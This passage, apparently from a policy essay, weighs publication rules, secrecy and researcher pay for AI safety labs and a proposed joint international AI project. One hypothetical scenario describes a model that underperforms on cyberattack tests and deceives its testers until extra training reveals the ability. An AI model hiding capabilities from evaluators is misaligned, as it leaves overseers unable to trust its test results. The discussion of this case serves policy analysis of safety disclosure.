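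The people who joined MIRI probably cared less about publishing than most researchers do, or shared its reasons for secrecy. MIRI also continued to list public work on the mathematical theory of agents, and told readers to expect papers by Soares and by Evan Hubinger and several colleagues. So its researchers could still build a public reputation with part of their work, as physicists at the weapons laboratories do.

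### Recruiting at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, publishes much more and recruits partly on that basis. In its job advertisement *Cyber Security researcher*, for a role measuring how well AI can carry out cyberattacks, AISI told candidates that the team's goal was to "carry out and publish scientific research".

AISI also offers access to models before their release, which is close to what drew Carlini to Anthropic. *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for AISI's cyber and autonomous systems team, listed tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview among the team's possible tasks. Impact came first in its list of what AISI offered, which also included colleagues with a high level of autonomy. The access is less complete than an employee's, because AISI can find a flaw in a model but the developer decides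 how to fix it.

The same advertisement listed total pay of £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including the "technical talent allowance" that AISI adds to civil service salaries. At $1.30 to the pound, the top of that range is about $190,000, roughly a quarter of the $700,000 to $800,000 that, according to an investor, recruiters were promising DeepMind researchers in 2023.

A researcher who turned down one of those offers to join AISI would give up about three-quarters of their possible pay, while the biologists in Stern's study gave up at most about a quarter to work for an employer that let them publish. The freedom to publish therefore cannot explain most of the sacrifice, especially since a safety researcher could also publish at Anthropic. Some people may join AISI to serve the public, others to judge AI companies without depending on them for a salary. Researchers who could not have got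 an offer from a leading lab give up much less.

Geoffrey Irving, a senior AI safety researcher, wrote on AISI's website that he joined because there was "a ton of important work" that such an organization was uniquely able to do. He mentioned its part in persuading companies and governments to make commitments at the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Irving was also trying to recruit readers, so he had reason to choose arguments he thought would appeal to them. His post is therefore useful evidence of what AISI expects researchers to want.

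AISI also keeps some of its work secret. In its research agenda, it wrote that the work was too sensitive for it to publish "the full scope of our methods and research objectives". A tester who described exactly how a model had helped design a weapon would be giving others instructions for designing one. AISI and MIRI started from opposite defaults, but both published some of their safety research and withheld the rest.

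Security vetting may limit AISI's recruiting more than secrecy does. AISI says the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, but a researcher who moved to London a year ago could be ineligible for one that does, even if they care little about publishing.

An open employer can lose people to a more secretive one. Wang led a team at AISI but returned to OpenAI in 2025, despite AISI's freedom to publish. She may have gone for the pay, the work or the chance to influence the company from inside.

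### Who explains a resignation

Public accounts exaggerate how many researchers leave because they cannot publish or speak. Someone who resigns over such a restriction is likely to write about it, while someone who leaves for a higher salary or a shorter commute rarely does. Suppose 100 safety researchers leave their labs, 20 of them mainly because of limits on publishing or speaking. If half of those 20 explain their reasons in public, and one in ten of the other 80 do, then 10 of the 18 public accounts, or 56 percent, would be about restrictions, although restrictions were the main cause of only 20 percent of the departures.

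Other factors, however, keep complaints and refusals out of public view. The strictest contracts silence the people who would have the most to complain about, and a former DeepMind researcher may not want to rely on Google's promise never to enforce the old clause. Carlini kept the details of his internal complaints private because he saw no compelling public interest in sharing them. Researchers who turn down a job that restricts publishing seldom have a reason to announce it.

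A survey of safety researchers could correct for much of this if it reached both those who had stayed and those who had left. As in Sauermann and Roach's surveys, respondents could state the salary they would want for jobs that differed only in their restrictions. One job would block safety papers, another only papers on training methods. A third would forbid public criticism, and a fourth would forbid unsupervised contact with outside evaluators. The answers would show whether researchers object to secrecy in general or only to particular kinds.

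If 300 randomly chosen safety researchers replied and 40 percent refused the job that blocked safety papers, the share among all safety researchers would probably be between about 34 and 46 percent. The answers would have to be anonymous, because some of the people whose views matter most have signed contracts that forbid criticism. The answers would still be hypothetical, but less so than PhD candidates' answers, because many safety researchers have already had a paper delayed or blocked and know how much they minded.

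## What restricted publication would cost a joint AI project

Governments that set up a joint AI project would have to choose its publication rule before anyone had run such a survey, but they can already roughly estimate the cost. Extra pay for researchers who are not allowed to publish would probably come to about 1 percent of the project's budget. Losing a few exceptional researchers could cost several times as much, and higher salaries would not bring them back.

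### Gaps in the proposals

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), a detailed plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European laboratory with 3,000 staff and a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. The laboratory would have two security tiers. Researchers in the lower tier, which could include interpretability, would share most of their work. The upper tier would cover models with dangerous capabilities and some defensive work, such as automated cybersecurity. Upper-tier staff would face occasional integrity tests and a programme for detecting insider threats.

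*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project in which secrecy is the exception. Hiding information without a clear security reason could end a whole research programme. Managers would assign each programme to a tier at the start, so recruits would know roughly how secret their work would be. But programmes would last five to seven years, and upper-tier teams would work with very few outsiders. A researcher could leave such a team after seven years with no public record of the work, because the plan gives staff no right to publish, even after a delay. It also allows for "wide security clearances" if AI becomes much more dangerous, so someone who joined an open programme might later find it closed.

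They focus more on salaries. They want the laboratory to set its own pay and hire from anywhere, and they warn against copying EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body. EuroHPC recruited only 21 more people in 2023, bringing its staff to 36. It blamed a shortage of administrators and the difficulty of finding rare specialists. EuroHPC provides supercomputers for other people's research, so secrecy is unlikely to explain its trouble hiring. A public AI project could fail to recruit for the same reasons, whatever its publication rule.

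*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, proposes a different model, based on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Nine founding countries led by the United States would pay one or more companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any economically useful task more cheaply than people. Forethought expects that the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project, and that making it international would help recruit them and persuade them to accept "arduous infosec measures" (strict information security). The paper does not propose a publication rule or a pay scale.

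Under Forethought's voting rules, releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Research papers are not on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would presumably be enough to approve them. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so a researcher in London or Tokyo might need Washington's approval to publish. Papers may be missing from the list only because Forethought had not yet considered publication. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) calls most of this work unfinished and says there are no plans to continue it.

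*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project under the US government's direct control. Drawing on interviews with experts, it recommends seven safeguards, including a board that could stop the project from training a new model. It does not discuss pay, recruitment or publication, but it suggests that the team developing ways to check compliance with AI treaties could work outside the main project, with less stringent clearances, because its technology is less sensitive. That arrangement would help with hiring.

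Belfield, who favours a US-led project with allies and companies, warns in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that the highest levels of security would "severely impact recruitment and retention" and slow research. Staff might need permission to attend a conference abroad and have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield does not estimate how many people would refuse to work this way. Most of these conditions have little to do with publishing, so a project with a generous publication rule could still put many people off.

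### The salary bill

A project with 1,000 researchers makes the arithmetic easy. The example below starts with a complete ban on publishing.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Salary in a job that allows publishing | $500,000 | Close to the average staff cost of €500,000 in the 2024 proposal |
| Candidates who accept silence for no extra pay | One-third | Sauermann and Roach's survey of PhD candidates |
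| Candidates who refuse at any salary | 10% | A guess |
| Extra pay the others want | One-third, or about $167,000 | Stern's headline 25% discount for publishing, which equals a 33% premium for silence |
| Replacements for those who refuse | Equally able, and drawn from the other two groups in proportion | A guess, and an optimistic one |

Of the first 1,000 candidates, about 333 would accept limits on publishing without extra pay, 567 would want more money and 100 would refuse. After replacing the 100, the project would employ about 370 people who wanted nothing extra and 630 who each wanted $167,000 more a year, for a total of about $105 million a year. To pay only that much, the project would have to know which candidates minded the limits, and those who didn't mind would gain by pretending they did. If it paid everyone the same premium, the total would be about $167 million a year.

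Over three years that comes to $315 million or $500 million. The budget in the 2024 proposal is about $35–40 billion, assuming $1.15 to the euro, so the premium would be a little under 1 percent of the budget in the first case and a little over 1 percent in the second. Computer chips alone would cost €13 billion. Even if all 3,000 of the proposed staff were researchers who received the premium, it would cost €1.5 billion, less than 5 percent of the total.

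The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Annual cost if only those who demand the premium get it | Annual cost if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $105 million | $167 million |
| One-sixth accept silence for free | $136 million | $167 million |
| Half accept silence for free | $74 million | $167 million |
| Nobody refuses outright | $111 million | $167 million |
| 20% refuse outright | $97 million | $167 million |
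| The premium is 15% | $47 million | $75 million |
| The premium is 100% | $315 million | $500 million |

The cost depends mostly on the size of the pay premium for accepting limits on publication. Even a premium that doubled everyone's salary would take only about 4 percent of the budget, so a project that can afford the chips can also afford the premium.

In the table, the salary bill falls by about $8 million when refusals rise from 10 to 20 percent, because fewer of the people still willing to join want extra pay. This saving is misleading on its own, because the project also loses twice as many candidates.

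### Losing the ablest researchers

The calculation so far assumes that the project can replace anyone who refuses with someone just as good. That is least likely to be true of its best candidates. If 30 percent of the 50 best refuse to work in secret at any salary, the project loses 15 of them.

To compare this loss with the salary bill, suppose the governments value the project's discoveries at what they pay for them, about $12 billion a year. Suppose also that the 50 best researchers would make half of the important discoveries. Each of the 50 then accounts for 1 percent of the total, and each of the other 950 researchers for about 0.05 percent. If the project replaced 15 of the best with 15 of the others, it would lose about 14 percent of its discoveries, worth $1.7 billion a year, or ten times the premium for the whole staff.

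The loss is much smaller if ability is more evenly spread.

| Share of important discoveries made by the 50 ablest | 5 refuse | 15 refuse | 25 refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 million | $190 million | $320 million |
| 25% | $250 million | $760 million | $1.3 billion |
| 50% | $570 million | $1.7 billion | $2.8 billion |

The estimate depends most on how much of the best work comes from a few people. If the top 50 researchers make only a tenth of the discoveries, losing 15 of them costs about as much as the salary premium. If they make half, the loss is nine times larger. The estimate depends next on how many would refuse to join. Nobody has measured either figure for AI researchers. The studies of pay show only that people who consider themselves abler ask for more money, not that they would refuse a job whatever it paid.

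These estimates are probably too high in two respects. Most of the $12 billion pays for computers, and the remaining researchers could use the computing time that the missing 15 would have had. Also, someone who chooses a university over the project will keep publishing, and the project can read those papers for free. The project would lose much more if that person joined a secretive competitor.

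But the estimates leave out people who would have joined if the missing 15 had. Juijn and colleagues think a joint project would need respected scientists to attract others, and say that hiring Geoffrey Irving helped the UK's AI institute attract people. If each refusal, including the later ones, leads to an average of 0.3 more, the project loses about 21 people instead of 15. To limit this risk, the project would do better to ask the 20 or 30 candidates it most wants what terms they would accept than to raise everyone's salary.

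### Four rules compared

A complete ban is only one of the rules that a joint project could adopt.

| Rule | What it protects | Whom it would probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full classification | Methods, findings and the fact that a result exists | Safety researchers who could publish elsewhere, and anyone who needs a public record |
| Selective publication | Training methods and other capabilities research | Capabilities researchers who want to publish, and safety researchers whose work is close to the boundary |
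| Publication after a fixed delay | The project's lead, for as long as the delay lasts | Researchers in close races, people about to change jobs, and people with urgent warnings |
| Review with a deadline and an appeal | Details that reviewers can identify as dangerous | Researchers who reject any censorship or distrust the reviewers |

Full classification gives the most protection, and governments know how to run it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the US Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for controlling sensitive AI research, although any such scheme would have to be constitutional. It also notes that physicists kept nuclear results secret before the government required it. Leo Szilard withheld a paper in February 1940 because he feared a German bomb. Classification prevents researchers from deciding for themselves what to withhold, and it also applies to harmless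 results.

Secret seminars and journals like those at the weapons laboratories could replace some of the lost recognition, but they would be worse than open publication at catching mistakes. During the Cold War, Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles. Belfield argues that secrecy helped cause these "bomber gap" and "missile gap" panics because too few people could check the facts. With too few people checking, an AI project might also wrongly believe that a rival was about to overtake it, and cut its safety tests.

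Selective publication would be cheaper than the salary calculation suggests, because the project's competitors keep secrets too. If 400 of the 1,000 researchers worked on safety and 600 on capabilities, the 600 could publish little about training methods at a leading company either. The project would therefore have to pay extra only to the safety researchers, who could publish at Anthropic, for example. Under a complete ban, their premium would cost about $42 million a year. If the project let them publish their safety work, as Nicholas Carlini's employer agreed to do, most of that cost would disappear.

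The two-tier plan from the Centre for Future Generations resembles selective publication, but it sorts programmes instead of papers. A team in the upper tier may write a harmless paper on how to design better tests, while one in the lower tier may discover something dangerous. Sorting each paper separately would take more work, but it would let the project publish many results that the two-tier plan would withhold for years.

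With a fixed delay, nobody has to judge what a paper is about. At the rate of rival discoveries assumed earlier, a one-year delay gives competitors a 39 percent chance of publishing the result first. If they do, the author loses credit and the project has little left to protect. The project could end the delay as soon as a rival publishes. It could also leave a dated copy of each manuscript with an outside archive, so the author can prove who had the result first.

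Instructions for building a weapon are as dangerous after a year's delay as they were on the first day, while a warning about a flaw in widely used models may be useless by then. The project would need exceptions that let it withhold some papers for longer and publish others sooner, and someone would have to review papers to decide which ones qualified.

None of these proposals includes a process for reviewing papers that has a deadline and allows appeals. The closest model is the procedure Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for staff who think the project is taking too much risk. It follows the practice of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, consider the objection. The employee can remain anonymous by sending a representative and can appeal the decision. A joint project could use similar panels to review blocked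 papers, which CERN's treaty does not provide for.

Reviewing papers properly would cost about $10 million a year, less than a tenth of the premium for a complete ban. This assumes that the 1,000 researchers submit 1,000 papers a year and that two reviewers each spend two days on every paper. The resulting 4,000 days of work would occupy 20 full-time reviewers, at $500,000 each.

The review deadline matters only if the paper comes out automatically when reviewers miss it. Automatic release is risky because an overworked reviewer could let something dangerous through. The project could allow one short extension if the reviewer gives the author a written reason.

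A joint project would also have to decide how many governments must object to block a paper. Forethought's design has nine founding members. If each independently objected to 5 percent of papers, about 37 percent would be blocked if one objection were enough, and almost none if five were required. Giving every member a veto could therefore restrict publication almost as much as classification, even if each government objected to few papers.

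### A safety finding that reveals a capability

Suppose a safety team at the project discovers that its model can break into computer networks but performs badly when tested on it. A short round of extra training brings the ability out. Other developers need the procedure to check their own models, but an attacker could use it to turn a freely available model into a better hacking tool.

If the project classified the finding, other developers would keep releasing models with the same hidden ability. If it published selectively, managers would have to decide whether to class the paper as safety research for its purpose or capabilities research for its effect. A one-year delay would keep the finding from other developers for a year and then make the procedure available to attackers.

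Reviewers who can divide a paper could do better by letting the team publish, under its members' names, that the model hid an ability, how often this happened and how the team measured it. The project would leave the training procedure out of the paper and send it privately to other developers. Juijn and colleagues propose a unit that could do this. It would assess risks from AI models, coordinate the disclosure of dangerous capabilities and stay independent of regulators, so that companies would be less afraid to report problems to it.

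Whether private sharing is better than publication depends on how many developers it reaches. Suppose there are five, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a serious incident within a year if it lacks the procedure and a 2 percent chance if it has it. Suppose also that publishing the procedure creates a 20 percent chance that an attacker causes an incident. The chance of at least one incident is then about 41 percent if the project shares nothing, 28 percent if it publishes the procedure and 10 percent if it tells all five developers privately. If it can tell only two of them, the chance is 30 percent, slightly higher than with full publication.

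These probabilities are invented, but the problem is realistic. A project run by the United States and its allies might not trust Chinese developers with a method for improving cyberattacks, even though Chinese models could hide the same ability. Private sharing also works only if nobody leaks the method. And the published half of the paper would tell attackers that a hidden ability exists, which gives them a reason to look for it.

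The authors would get public credit and see other developers use their work. They would still have reason to suspect their managers' motives, because the paper also shows that the project's own model deceived its testers. An appeal panel could ask whether the managers would have cleared the same finding about a competitor's model. It could also set a date to reconsider publishing the omitted procedure, perhaps once developers have had time to fix their models.

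Governments could face the same dilemma in diplomacy. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that if a US project pauses because of an extreme risk, the United States should tell China, ideally with evidence of the dangerous capability that China can verify. American officials would then have to prove that the hidden capability was real without revealing how to bring it out. They might let Chinese inspectors choose a test network and watch the model break into it. The inspectors would find this easier to believe if Chinese scientists had already read a public paper on how the team measured the capability.

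### If researchers have no rival employer

The project has to compensate researchers for limits on publishing because they can work elsewhere. Forethought's design would remove many of those alternatives. Member countries would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, and other countries would lose access to AI-related trade if they trained such models without permission.

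Suppose a researcher's best alternative is then a university post that pays $200,000 and allows publishing. If the researcher wants a third more to give up publishing, the project has to offer only about $267,000, compared with $667,000 in the earlier example. The project saves about $400,000, but the researcher gives up just as much freedom and is paid less for it.

A monopoly on frontier research would reduce the extra salary the project had to pay for secrecy. The project would still lose the people who refuse to accept secrecy at any salary, and their absence would do more harm because they could no longer do frontier research at a competitor and publish results the project could use. Outside checks would also become more valuable, since no other laboratory could repeat the project's most important experiments.

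Researchers might also have more bargaining power than the salary figures suggest. A single project would depend on a few specialists it could not easily replace, and they could refuse to join unless it changed its terms. Rabi and Bacher did this over military control of Los Alamos, even though physicists then also had few other places to do the work.

Forethought's project could hire several companies, which might still compete for staff with higher pay, better managers or more interesting work. But they would probably all have to follow the project's publication rule, so a researcher could move between them without gaining any freedom to publish.

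Unhappy researchers would also be a greater security risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could enforce worldwide limits on such research. Its suggestions include international inspections, protected channels for whistleblowers, and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join secret projects. Research needs relatively few chips, which makes a hidden laboratory hard to detect. If a publication ban drove experienced people out of the only legal project, a few might be tempted to join an illegal one.

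Competitors could also remain in business but become more secretive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that the US government help AI companies obtain official clearance for their facilities, and that labs outside classified programmes create their own similar systems. Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to adopt the highest security levels unless the government requires their competitors to do the same. If the government did, the joint project would lose fewer people to those companies, but it would still have to compete with universities and with companies in countries that had not tightened their rules.

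### If AI systems do much of the research

A project whose AI systems do most of the research would need fewer people, and it would not have to pay the AI systems extra to accept limits on publishing. If 100 researchers could do the work of 1,000, the salary premium in the example would fall from $105 million a year to about $10 million.

The effect of losing the best researchers is harder to predict. If people still have to choose which problems the AI systems work on, one person with excellent judgement could direct a large share of the project's computing power, and losing that person would do more harm than it does now. If AI systems also become better at choosing problems, the loss may hardly matter. Attracting people who can be trusted to supervise the work might then matter more than attracting brilliant researchers.

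Reviewing papers would become much more expensive if AI sped up research. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours overseeing it. In the earlier example, the project would need 600 reviewers instead of 20, and their cost would rise from $10 million to $300 million a year, more than the premium for a complete ban. AI systems could do the first reading, but the project would then rely on them to judge research produced by other AI systems, possibly including research about their own faults. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a firm limit on how much AI may speed up the project, so that people can keep up. Limiting the number of papers sent to reviewers would also help, and would make teams choose the results that outsiders most need to see.

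Fixed publication delays would also become more restrictive as research sped up. If research moved at 30 times its present pace, a six-month delay would hold back a result while the field did what now takes 15 years. By the time the paper appeared, the model it described might no longer be in use. To keep the same balance between secrecy and openness, a project would have to shorten its delays.

Even if the staff cared less about credit, outsiders would have more reason to want the safety results. A small staff that relied on AI systems for its experiments could easily miss an error that the systems shared, and nobody else would have access to the models. The project might therefore need to publish its safety research so that outsiders could find its mistakes, even if every researcher it wanted would have joined without the right to publish.
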